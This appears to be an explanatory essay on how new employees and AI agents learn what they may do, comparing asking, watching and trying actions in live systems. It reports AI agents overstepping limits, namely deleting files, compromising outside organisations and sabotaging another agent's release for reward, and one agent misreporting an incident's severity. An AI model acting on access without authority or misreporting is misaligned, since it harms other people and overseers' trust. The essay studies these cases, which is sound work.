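# Trying an Action to Learn the Rules, or Asking First: New Employees and AI Agents in Live Systems

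## Three kinds of limit and three ways to learn them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools to take actions, such as running code, calling other programs, editing files or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use agents by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Many agents now work in live systems, which real people or businesses depend on, so their actions have real effects. These agents often do not know exactly what they may do. They can ask the person they work for, look at how others behave, or act and see what happens. New employees face much the same choice in their first weeks.

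Suppose a company's shared storage is nearly full, and an IT manager tells an agent to free some space. The agent finds a 400-gigabyte project folder that has no owner's name or description, and no one has changed a file in it for eleven months. Deleting the folder would finish the job, but the agent cannot tell whether anyone needs it.

Suppose a new employee, told to tidy a shared drive, finds the same folder. The employee can ask someone at the next desk, will overhear things at lunch, and would probably feel somewhat embarrassed about deleting a stranger's work. The agent has only the instruction, its tools and whatever text it can find. It also works much faster, so it could delete the folder before anyone in the office knew there was a question about it.

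The manager in this story, or the company behind the manager, is the principal, which is the person or organisation on whose behalf the employee or the agent acts. The term comes from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. The legal definition treats the agent as a person, but from here on "agent" means the AI system, except in discussions of the law.

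A trial action, or probe, is an action someone takes at least partly to find out what happens or who objects. Renaming the folder and waiting for a complaint is a trial action, but deleting it because one is sure it is rubbish is not. A colleague who wanted the files may mind their loss just as much whatever the motive.

### Technical permission, delegated authority and accepted practice

Technical permission is what the system will let an agent do. In the example, an administrator has given the agent write access to the whole drive because setting permissions folder by folder would take days. Write access includes deletion, so the command would work, but that doesn't establish that the agent is authorized to run it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish between what an agent can invoke with its available tools and what it is authorized to do. *Assurance-Conditioned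 Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a finance example in which a research agent can technically build a valid request to a broker, although its rules forbid it to place an order.

Delegated authority is what the principal has actually allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. The manager's instruction to free some space may or may not have covered this folder. The manager may have been thinking only of temporary files and old installers, or might have been glad to lose anything untouched since last year. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives nearly the same example of a misunderstood task, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

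Courts have long dealt with vague instructions between people, and the law does not expect a principal to spell everything out. Under the American Law Institute's rule, a human agent has actual authority for an act when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it. The rule extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. A law text on Open Casebook illustrates this with a brake repair. A customer who asks for one doesn't need to authorise the use of a half-inch socket, but it would be odd to read the request as permission to open a research laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering the parts lies somewhere in between. So does deleting the unlabelled folder, because deleting things is an ordinary way to free space, but the manager may not have had this folder in mind.

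Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, apply the legal idea to AI agents and argue that an agent can exceed its authority even when nothing valuable is lost. In their example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent produces the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. The deleted messages were promotions, so the user has lost nothing important. But the agent has taken a decision that she had kept for herself, and she now has reason to wonder what else it will do. By the same reasoning, deleting the folder can exceed the agent's authority even if the folder held only duplicates.

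Accepted practice is what the other people affected by an action treat as normal, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, the video team may never have labelled the raw footage it keeps in the folder, because everyone on the team knows what it is. Or people in the office may usually post a message a week before deleting something shared. An agent could not learn either fact from its access rights or the manager's instruction. These colleagues are not the agent's principals, but they are still relevant to it. OpenAI wants its models to favour approaches that disrupt non-users, as well as users, as little as possible.

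In the folder case, the system allows the deletion, but the manager may not have meant it and a colleague may object. Other combinations are possible. The manager might explicitly order the deletion, and the video team would still object with good reason. The manager might approve the deletion, but the system might block it. Or the office might clear out old folders every spring without complaint, while the manager wanted only a list from this agent. Knowing one limit gives some evidence about the others, since an administrator who withholds delete rights probably does not want deletions, but that evidence is weak.

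Ordinary access control checks only technical permission, meaning whether a credential permits a call. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a system also check whether the user's current request justifies the call. This would help with the manager but not with the video team, whose wishes appear in neither the credential nor the request.

### Asking, watching and trying

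The most direct way for an agent to learn a limit is to stop and ask the manager. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for a missing fact ("Whose folder is this?") from requests for permission ("May I delete it?"). An agent can know every fact about the folder and still lack permission to delete it. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, its coding agent Claude Code sought approval before an action in 11% of the cases where it stopped of its own accord, and offered the user a choice between approaches in 35%.

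A question takes the principal's time and attention, and that part of the work waits for the answer. Too many questions can also make later answers less reliable, since OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may fall into the habit of confirming everything. Even a considered answer may be poor. The manager may not know whose folder it is, and an owner, once found, has little reason to give anything up. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015), a case study from the company's IT department, reports that server owners typically replied that they needed their servers, and that in some cases they were simply hoarding them.

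Watching means learning from what others do. The new employee notices who opens which folders and how colleagues clear out old material. An agent would more likely read access logs, internal guides and records of earlier deletions. This takes the learner's time but almost none of anyone else's. Watching can miss rare events, however. A folder that nobody has touched for eleven months may hold the papers for a yearly audit. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, a later account of the same effort, reports that the company's engineers found machines that people needed only a few days a month or at busy times of the year.

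Trying means acting and observing the response. New employees do it when they depart from a presumed rule to see the reaction, a tactic that researchers on newcomers call testing limits. System administrators do it with the "scream test", in which they switch off a server of unknown ownership and see who complains. Microsoft did this before moving its systems to the cloud and found that about 15% of its machines had no use. The 2015 case study describes a gentler version in which each stage lasted a week. The IT team first put up a login window asking users to get in touch, then made the server restart every four hours, then disabled its services, and finally requested permission to decommission it. In seven months, 15,000 servers went through the process, with a 98% response rate within 30 days.

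Trying had an impressive record here, where simply asking had worked badly. But the IT department ran the test as an official programme, could reverse each stage quickly, and still asked before the final step. An agent that invented its own scream test for the folder would have no official programme behind it, and would have to make sure that it could reverse each stage quickly and that it asked before the final step.

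Objections can also come late. *Audit By Shutting Stuff Down* (2007), a post on the system administration blog The Lone Sysadmin, describes notices, web pages and announcements in meetings that get no reply. Someone then asks for the service back an hour after the shutdown, or sometimes a month after. The software company Red Hat has described a 30-day routine that begins with notifications and leaves the machine unplugged for two weeks before disposal. Anyone who took a month to notice would be too late to get the machine back. Microsoft itself now learns mostly by watching, using ownership records and usage data, and its engineers describe the old shutdown test as crude.

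The choice between asking and trying is partly a choice about whose time to use. Asking about the folder takes a minute or two from the manager who set the task, while a trial may take an afternoon from someone on the video team who never agreed to it.

### Four grades of trial action

People use the word "trying" for very different actions. The agent with the folder could take at least four of them, and they differ mainly in what they leave behind.

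The agent can list the files, check their sizes and dates, and look for names without changing anything. Most principals would find it irritating to approve each of these steps. But if the folder holds salary records, opening them may go beyond what the manager allowed. Sending a file to an outside service to find out what it is could be worse, since, as Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. For the same reason, OpenAI counts a web request that contains sensitive user data as a side effect, even when the request only fetches a page.

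An agent can preview an action with a dry run, which reports what the action would do without doing it, for instance by listing every file that a deletion would remove. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes a program that shows the user such a list when an agent asked to clean up old files tries to use the delete command. The list shows which files would be deleted, but not who would miss them. A preview is also only as reliable as the tool behind it. Tools under this standard can be labeled read-only, and the project warns that a dishonest supplier can put that label on a tool that deletes files.

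It can make a change that someone can undo, such as renaming the folder, blocking access to it for a week, or moving it to the trash. Pochampally gives a smaller example, in which a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a generated thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. Deleting it permanently is a different matter, even though the instruction is the same and the system allows both. In the case of the company's folder, even a reversible change can do harm, because an editor with a three o'clock deadline will miss it if the footage isn't restored until evening. Also, files in the trash still take up space on most systems, so the manager's request isn't fulfilled until someone empties the trash, which can't be undone.

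The third kind of limit concerns irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo in the time available with reasonable effort and expense. Whether a deletion can be undone depends as much on the surrounding system as on the command. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Claude, while doing the routine job of renumbering pages, deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude got the files back only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. A television production seems to have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season and months of work with it. Both people and agents can find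 it hard to tell beforehand whether a deletion can be undone.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual calls, and the sample covers one company's models and leans heavily towards software work. Even so, that is one call in 125, and an agent can make 125 calls in a single long task.

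In a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions don't affect the live system, the agent could delete the folder repeatedly without any colleague noticing. In the live system, someone has to decide which of the four grades of action an agent may carry out without asking first. Hardly anyone would want an agent to ask before every file listing, or to permanently erase an unknown folder without asking. The harder cases are changes like the week of blocked access, where the likely harm is small but falls on people who had no say, and changes that the agent wrongly believes it can undo.

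## How new employees test limits, and what studies found

New employees have to learn limits without a complete list of them. *What's It Supposed to Be?*, a thesis by Harrison (2014), describes a 1970s account by John Van Maanen, who studied how people settle into organisations. In Van Maanen's view, senior staff do not automatically press the rules on a recruit. The recruit has to pick up cues, work out how far colleagues can stray from normal behaviour, and learn why people accept some conduct and object to other conduct. Recruits can learn much of this by asking and watching, but some also overstep a limit to see what happens.

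### The tactic, step by step

Miller and Jablin (1991), in *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, called this tactic testing limits. They describe a newcomer creating a situation that other people must respond to, then studying the response. A busy colleague can put off a question or answer it vaguely, but a report sent to a client without approval is harder to ignore, and even letting it pass is a kind of response. The other tactics they list are asking directly, hinting, asking a third party, steering a casual conversation towards the subject, observing, and comparing what one sees with past experience.

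New employees test limits in two ways. In "Garfinkeling", named after the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, the newcomer intentionally breaks a rule to find out how much it matters to existing staff. In what Miller and Jablin call "testing", the newcomer departs from a guideline to learn about a relationship, such as how much freedom a supervisor will allow. Suppose an office expects everyone at a nine o'clock meeting. Someone who arrives at 9.15 to see whether anybody minds is Garfinkeling. Someone who misses the meeting for a client call, without asking first, and watches how the supervisor reacts is testing. One act can serve both purposes, and colleagues will usually notice only the absence or lateness, not the reason for it.

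In *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?*, Pringle gives an example from her old job as an office coordinator at a staffing company. A new coordinator there might test limits by intentionally not logging an employee's request for paid leave.

The coordinator's colleagues seem to log every request, but nobody has told her whether this is a strict rule or only a habit, so she has to guess. She tests her guess by leaving out one request, for a single Friday. On the Thursday her manager asks why the rota shows the employee at work the next day, and mentions a client who is expecting to see him. This could mean that the rule is strict, that it is strict only when a client is involved, or that this manager just dislikes surprises. She might respond by logging everything, or by logging requests that affect clients at once and leaving the others until the end of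 the week. The looser routine would rely on a new guess, which she has not tested. If nobody had said anything on the Thursday, she would have learned less than she might think.

She could have asked instead, but a manager may recite the official rule whether or not anyone follows it. The manager's annoyance on the Thursday was a real reaction, which is the best argument for the tactic. But as with the video team's folder, someone else stood to lose from the trial, in this case the employee who wanted the Friday off.

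Miller and Jablin propose that whether newcomers test limits or ask depends on their uncertainty, the people they could ask, the information they want, the social risk of asking, their personality and the setting. A question can make the asker look incompetent. Smith (1993), in *New Employee Adaptation*, describes a laboratory experiment by Northcraft and Ashford that gives this some support. The researchers used an aptitude test to influence how well people expected to perform, and those with low expectations asked for less feedback, especially when they had to ask in public. Testing limits lets newcomers avoid admitting that they do not know something, though it may make them look careless or defiant.

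The 1991 article presents a theoretical model and propositions for other researchers to check. It contains no data on how often newcomers test limits or whether they learn the right lesson from doing so.

### Garfinkel's breaching experiments

Garfinkel himself studied assumptions that people share so completely that they never state them, not new employees. He exposed these assumptions by having someone behave as if they were false. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, describes several of these "breaching experiments". One kind involved bargaining over a fixed-price item in a chain store. In another, Garfinkel told students to start a conversation with a friend and insist that the friend clarify commonplace remarks, without mentioning that this was an exercise.

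Another took place in the students' homes, where Garfinkel asked them to spend between 15 minutes and an hour acting like boarders. They had to be polite and circumspect, avoid anything personal, use formal address, and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students did not carry it out. Some of the other students' families reacted with astonishment or embarrassment, and some with anger. They demanded to know what was wrong and whether the student was sick. Life went back to normal once the students explained themselves, though one student's sister replied coldly, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know." Most families were not amused, and most had not found the experience instructive.

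The families reacted strongly to good manners, which break no household rule and would have pleased them in a visitor. They relied on a shared understanding of how a son or daughter acts at home to make sense of what the student did. When the student's behavior no longer fit that understanding, they looked for another explanation, such as illness. Harvey notes that people are usually good at moving between sets of assumptions, as a teenager does between a disco and a job interview. The families, however, had no sign that such a change was under way.

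Someone who breaks a rule at work to learn from the reaction may get a strong reaction that reveals little about where the limit lies. The families' questions that Harvey quotes are all about the student, and none of them states the rule the student had broken. A newcomer may also be in a worse position than the students were, because a family knows how its own child normally behaves, while colleagues who met someone last week may take the breach for that person's normal conduct. The students could also end the episode by explaining it, but a coordinator who tells her manager that the missing leave request was a test has probably made things worse.

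The comparison with newcomers is limited because Garfinkel's students already knew the assumption they were breaking and wanted to make it visible, whereas a newcomer often does not know whether a rule exists. These were also not experiments in the usual scientific sense, because Garfinkel used no controls and was not trying to establish a cause. They show how badly people can react when someone breaches an assumption they had never thought to question, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a breach at work would provoke anger.

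### Trial and error in one's own work

Most research on how newcomers learn by trying things concerns something much milder than testing limits. In Smith's survey, experimentation means learning through trial and error while doing one's own tasks, which doesn't require breaking a rule. For example, an accounts clerk might try one spreadsheet layout, see that the totals do not match, and try another. The questionnaire asked newcomers how often they experimented on their own to find out how to perform tasks, use equipment and handle problems.

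The survey covered 253 people who had been in their jobs for about a year or less, at seven organisations that included a university, a food manufacturer and a telecommunications company. About 30% of them were engineers. They rated how often they used each way of learning to do the work, from 1 (very infrequently) to 5 (very frequently). Experimentation had the highest average, at 3.91. Observation averaged 3.11, asking coworkers 2.52 and asking supervisors 2.37. The high score for experimentation is not very surprising because, as Smith points out, every newcomer does some of it just by doing the job.

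Newcomers who had been there longer asked fewer questions. Those in their first 13 weeks averaged 2.88 for asking coworkers, compared with 2.13 for those who had been there 37 weeks or more. The average for experimentation stayed close to 3.9 regardless of tenure. Smith surveyed each person only once, so these figures compare different people and don't show how anyone changed over time.

Smith found that discretion, meaning the freedom to decide how to do one's tasks, had the strongest link with experimentation of the job characteristics in the survey. Among people whose jobs were otherwise similar on the survey's measures, someone whose discretion was one standard deviation higher tended to score about a third of a standard deviation higher on experimentation (a standardised coefficient of 0.33), or roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. A likely reason is that a job with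 a lot of discretion has no set method, so the newcomer has to develop one.

Newcomers also experimented somewhat less when their supervisors more often explained how to do the work (coefficient −0.18). Help from supervisors and coworkers accounted for only 3% of the variation in experimentation. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it is unclear which came first. Newcomers may try things because nobody has explained them, or supervisors may explain less to newcomers they see working things out alone.

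### Does trying teach more than asking?

For *Organizational Socialization as a Learning Process* (1992), Ostroff and Kozlowski surveyed 151 newcomers at various organisations after an average of 17 weeks in the job, and again several months later. According to Smith's summary, these newcomers learned more about their tasks from experimentation than from watching others, and their use of experimentation grew between the two surveys. They got about as much information from supervisors and coworkers as from observation, but only information from observation and experimentation was associated with greater knowledge of the task.

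This finding may not show that trying works better than asking, because people who already understand a job may need fewer answers from others and be better able to experiment usefully. A similar problem arises in Morrison's (1993) *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, which surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. Those who asked coworkers more technical questions had mastered their tasks less well. Morrison's explanation was that newcomers who doubted their competence asked more, not that the answers harmed them. Those who asked supervisors more technical questions had mastered their tasks better.

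The accountants also differed from Smith's sample in getting technical information mainly by asking. They used observation mainly for other kinds of information. Part of the difference may arise because Morrison's results compared asking with observing and did not include experimentation. But Smith's newcomers also reported observing more than asking, so that cannot be the whole explanation. In an earlier study, Morrison suggested that supervisors in her sample were unusually easy to approach because they were accountants themselves and only two years ahead of the newcomers. Asking is much more worthwhile when someone nearby knows the answer and does not mind giving it.

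Smith also had coworkers' ratings of the newcomers, which helped check whether experimentation worked. Newcomers who experimented more rated their own mastery of the job slightly higher, with a coefficient of 0.13. When coworkers rated them, the coefficient was 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

It is hard to know whether the newcomers' or their coworkers' ratings of mastery were more accurate. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and coworkers did not agree especially well with each other either. The newcomers also chose which coworkers received the questionnaire, and only a third of the newcomers Smith contacted replied.

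Experimentation had a clearer link with innovation, which Smith defined as changing the methods or aims of one's job. Coworkers' ratings showed a link in the same direction as the newcomers' own ratings, but it was weaker and did not hold in every version of the analysis. This finding may not add much, because people who keep trying new ways of doing a task will almost inevitably change some of their methods.

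The surveys are reasonable evidence that trial and error in one's own work is common and often useful. They provide no such evidence about breaking rules on purpose, because they did not cover it. A cook who tries a hotter pan is experimenting, while one who knowingly sends out undercooked risotto to see how the head chef reacts is testing limits, and that test also affects the diners. Some cases fall in between, such as a cook who tries a hotter pan without knowing that the chef has forbidden it.

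The agent with the full storage drive would be experimenting in Smith's sense if it tried two ways of compressing its own temporary files, but not if it deleted the unlabelled folder to see who complained.

### How often newcomers break rules on purpose

The evidence on deliberate testing is much thinner. *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* (Miller, 1996) tested the 1991 model experimentally. The results separated five tactics: direct questions, indirect questions, third parties, observation and testing. Testing therefore seems to be a distinct tactic rather than an awkward way of asking. Which tactics newcomers used varied with the type of information they wanted, the person who had it, the social risk of seeking it, and their department. The differences between departments suggest that habits of asking and trying may vary even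 within one organisation. However, these findings are about which tactics newcomers choose, and the tactic they choose may teach them the wrong thing.

Harrison studied actual behaviour in one season of *Hell's Kitchen*, an American television contest in which aspiring chefs run a restaurant under the chef Gordon Ramsay and one of them leaves in each episode. Across the season's 16 episodes, Harrison found 442 utterances in which contestants sought information. Of these, 378 (about 86%) were direct questions, and only six (1.4%) tested limits.

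Contestants aimed four of those six tests at superiors, even though they directed only 18 of their 442 attempts to learn something at superiors. More than a fifth of their attempts with superiors were tests, compared with 2 of the 321 they made with fellow contestants. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance, but it would make sense for people to test limits mainly with those who have the power to set them.

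The contestants who tested limits got negative feedback. Harrison concludes that contestants mostly avoided the tactic because it fell outside the kitchen's norms and had consequences. Someone who might be sent home that week would understandably prefer to ask. Harrison also suggests that a workplace that values what newcomers bring might see the same act as confident and even praise it. That is plausible, but the thesis covers only one kitchen, so Harrison could not check it. Mistakes are also easier to undo in a kitchen, where a cook can throw away the risotto and start again, than in organisations that rule out trial because a single mistake could kill people.

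A television contest is an unusual source of evidence about ordinary work. Producers choose contestants who will be entertaining, and editors might cut a dull test or keep a dramatic one, so the true share could be higher or lower than 1.4%. The count also omits silent tests because it covers only what people said.

Harrison left observation out of the count because only an interview afterwards could show what a contestant was trying to learn by watching. But testing limits depends on intention just as much. One of the thesis's examples is a contestant who undercooks the risotto on purpose to see the reaction, which on a screen looks the same as undercooking it through lack of skill. Two coders reached good agreement on how to classify the tactics, after a first attempt that fell short, but they could agree and both be wrong about what a contestant intended.

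Ramsay, like any manager, has the same problem as the coders. A manager may treat an employee who breaks a rule to learn about it as careless, and the employee may then draw conclusions about the rule from what was really a judgement of the employee. Asking people about their intentions would help researchers, though employees might not readily admit in a survey to breaking rules on purpose.

Most of these data are also old. The surveys of newcomers date from the early 1990s, before remote work and workplace chat were common. A newcomer today may have fewer chances to overhear colleagues discussing a rule, or to see how a manager reacts when someone breaks it. A written reply of "fine" is also easier to misunderstand than a conversation in person.

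Neither Smith nor Harrison checked whether newcomers' conclusions about the rules were correct. This is the most important gap in their studies for anyone deciding whether to test a limit. The coordinator who decides that leave requests matter only when a client is involved may believe this for months, until someone in payroll finds the records are wrong.

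## What a trial tells an agent, and what only the principal can tell it

The coordinator who left out a leave request had to interpret a puzzled question from her manager. An agent that tries an action in a computer system usually gets a written response within seconds, and it is often more exact than a manager's reaction. But software enforces only some of the limits an agent has to respect.

### How an agent probes a system

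Most probes are ordinary steps in a job. An agent lists a directory to see which files exist, opens a few, runs a project's tests to see whether a change broke anything, or calls a tool and reads the result. If a call fails, the error message is added to the text the model uses to work out its next step.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that agents often responded to a failed call by apologising, because the raw error message did not explain how to recover. The system it describes adds specific advice, such as rereading a file that has changed since the agent last read it. After three failed attempts to recover from the same error, the agent can move on or ask the user for help.

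Retrying makes sense when a file is out of date, but it makes less sense after "permission denied". An administrator may have blocked the action on purpose, and reaching the same file by another route could be what they wanted to prevent.

### Exploring before the task

Agents that explore well tend to do better. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested 13 models on grid maps with hidden tasks. How often a model wasted moves while exploring accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates. This is partly built into the game, since an agent cannot finish a task it has not found.

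In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore an unfamiliar environment before giving them a task. In this method, called Explore-then-Act, an agent spends up to 100 steps learning about the environment. It then writes a summary of the layout, what each object is good for and which actions failed, and this summary goes into the instructions for the real task. The three simulated environments were a household, a world with scientific rules to discover, and a crafting game with hidden recipes.

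Each agent's exploration score was the share it found of the facts that a competent explorer should discover in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. Three small open models found between 22% and 31%, and some of them gave up early. In the household environment, Qwen3-4B stopped after an average of 19 steps out of 100.

Qwen3-4B then attempted the tasks with each explorer's summary. The summary from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points and the one from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0, but its own summary lowered it by 2.2. Summaries from only ten steps of exploration also made its results in the household worse than no exploration at all, which the researchers attribute to incomplete notes that distract the agent.

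Training can make an agent better or worse at learning by exploring. Training Qwen3-4B only to complete tasks reduced the share of facts it found from 28.5% to 18.8%. A version trained alternately on tasks and exploration succeeded 79.5% of the time when it explored first, compared with 73.5% for the version trained only on tasks.

Agents also learn little about a place while working in it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 224 tasks in 30 text-game worlds and then quizzed them, a method they call Task2Quiz. The 1,967 questions covered things like where an object was, which rooms connected and which key fitted which lock. A question counted as unanswerable if the agent had never had the chance to see the answer.

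GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks but answered 50% of the questions correctly. It did best on questions about where things were (63%) and worst on those about hidden properties (36%), such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can discover only by trying to open it. Qwen3-32B completed fewer tasks (34%) but answered more questions correctly (59%). Its higher score may come partly from the marking, because an agent that saw less would face more questions whose correct answer was that it could not know. Even so, an agent that has completed a dozen jobs on a company's shared drive may know very little about who owns the folders.

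Exploring harmed nobody in all these simulations, because nobody lived in the household or needed the objects. On a company's drive, a hundred steps of exploration could include moving, renaming or overwriting other people's files. An agent could restrict itself to listing and reading files, but then it would miss whatever it can learn only by acting, as with the locked box.

### Deciding when to stop looking

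*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) penalizes each exploratory step. Its simplest test has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor such as 0.9, or commit to a box and take whatever is inside. The best rule is to commit as soon as one box's chance of holding the prize exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check the most likely box that remains.

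Suppose the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Committing at once is then worth 0.6 on average. With a discount of 0.9, checking first is worth more, about 0.86. With a discount of 0.5, each check reduces the payoff so much that checking first is worth only 0.45, and the agent should commit at once.

A small open model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best strategy in 23% of games when its instructions left out the probabilities and in 94% when they included them. This is not very surprising, since nobody can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities. But the model also needed to reason at length. With its reasoning mode off, it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games, even when given the probabilities.

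In a more realistic experiment, the agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, such as which character separated the columns. It could run a small test to learn one detail or just run the code, and both reduced its reward. The untrained agent and a version trained to maximise its reward both always tested first, even when a failed run would have reduced the reward very little.

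The researchers then gave the agents a separate program's estimates of the format, which were based on the filename and correct about 67% of the time. With these estimates, agents began to run the code first when the penalty for failure was small and to test first when it was large. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

An agent may also misjudge its own chance of being wrong. On a set of factual questions, the confidence that Qwen3-8B expressed differed from its real accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting the confidence figures against questions with known answers reduced the gap to about 3 points. An agent deciding whether a folder is safe to delete has no similar set of past folders to check its confidence against.

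The penalties in these tests were also subtracted from the agent's own reward. When an agent tries something on a shared drive, some of the harm may fall on an editor in the video team, and nobody has told the agent how much weight to give that harm.

### Searching when only the user knows

More searching is of little use if only the user has the missing information. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DiscoBench, that tests whether agents notice this. It contains 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points that the researchers made ambiguous or factually wrong. For example, a question might identify a book only by its author, who wrote several. At each point the agent could search the web, ask the user or answer. A second model played the user and had a clue that identified the right book.

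The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. The ambiguity caused much of the difficulty, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 40.8% to 81.0% when the researchers removed the ambiguities from the questions.

Agents that searched and then asked got past an ambiguous point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched a great deal before guessing. Tao and colleagues suggest that the heavy searchers had often already found several candidates, which gave them reason to suspect an ambiguity, but kept searching when they could have asked. The extra searching didn't necessarily cause the lower score, because agents may have searched longest at the hardest points. The simulated user also always had a useful clue, which a real manager may not.

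Some models rarely asked questions, though the ones they asked were good. Qwen3.6-Max averaged 0.07 questions per task, or about one every 14 tasks, and about 95% of them were on target. A warning that the request might be ambiguous helped most models, but it raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

### A successful call does not show authority

The agents in DiscoBench needed to know what the user meant, but an agent that knows this may still lack authority for a particular step. It can't find out whether it has that authority by trying the step. The delete command would work on the unlabelled folder whether or not the manager wanted it deleted, so the agent would learn only what its credential allows.

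*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies what agents do when their permissions are wider than their assignments. Kanchi argues that this is normal because companies grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while an agent's work can change every hour. In the study, a violation is any action that changes something and that the system permits but the agent's assignment doesn't cover.

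Agents have already caused damage by mistaking access for authority. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had mistakenly treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise.

Kanchi's main experiment simulated two software releases. Two copies of the same model, working separately, each had to get one release through a series of automated jobs by round 12, using a shared pool of machines. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own release, but its role let it cancel or restart jobs in both. Cancelling a job in the other agent's release made that release fail and cut the other agent's score from 100 to 0. The system allowed such actions and only recorded them.

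Nobody told the agents to interfere with each other. In simulations, an agent playing as well as possible could finish by round 9 or 10 without touching the other release. A fixed program counted violations by comparing the logs with the written assignments, so the count did not depend on anyone's judgement of what an agent had intended.

The experiment varied three conditions while the tools and permissions stayed the same:

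- The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on how it compared with the other agent. In the competitive version, the reward was 50 plus half the difference between the two scores, so ruining a release that would have scored 100 was worth 50 points.
- The agent's list of possible actions either included the action against the other release or left it out. The tool for carrying it out was available in both cases.
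- The instructions either stated what that action would achieve or did not.

Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each combination with three models. The table shows how many episodes included an agent interfering with the other release. In the rows marked "either", the count was zero in both versions.

| Reward | Action listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
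| Own result | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Permissions were the same in every row, so they cannot explain these differences. No agent interfered unless the action was on its list. Competition alone clearly changed the behavior of only Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under competition, stating the action's effect made all three models interfere more.

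These agents were seeking an advantage rather than trying to learn a rule. In 347 of 396 violations, the agent's written reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing against the other agent. But the system's response would have misled an agent that was trying to learn a rule, because the command succeeded and the score improved, with no sign that the job belonged to somebody else.

The experiment has some weaknesses. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions, so some of its zeros may only mean that it did nothing. The agent that started behind did not finish its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes, so the harmless route to success exists in simulation, but no agent took it.

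Kanchi found a similar pattern in a second setting, where each agent handled one security incident and both needed the same slot for urgent cases. When the action was listed and its effect stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 episodes. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes across both settings. The samples are small, so a model with no violations in 10 episodes could still have a true violation rate of up to about 26%. Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

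About 88% of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose incident it was. An agent that holds back because an action would hurt someone may go ahead when the action looks harmless, as when a user's assistant deleted a handful of promotional emails.

Kanchi also tested two ways of enforcing assignments in a version of the security setting where both agents had time to finish. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on an incident outside the agent's assignment, and the other was a smaller model that judged each action beforehand. Without either defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes, and in 15 episodes the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 24 episodes, and the other agent missed such a deadline in 14. Each defence stopped all the interference and reduced missed deadlines to one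 at most.

The remaining missed deadline occurred because an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the urgent slot. Neither defence caught this because it was within the agent's assignment. Both defences also relied on a complete and accurate record of who owned what. If the company with the unlabelled folder had had such a record, its agent would have been much less uncertain.

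### What silence is worth

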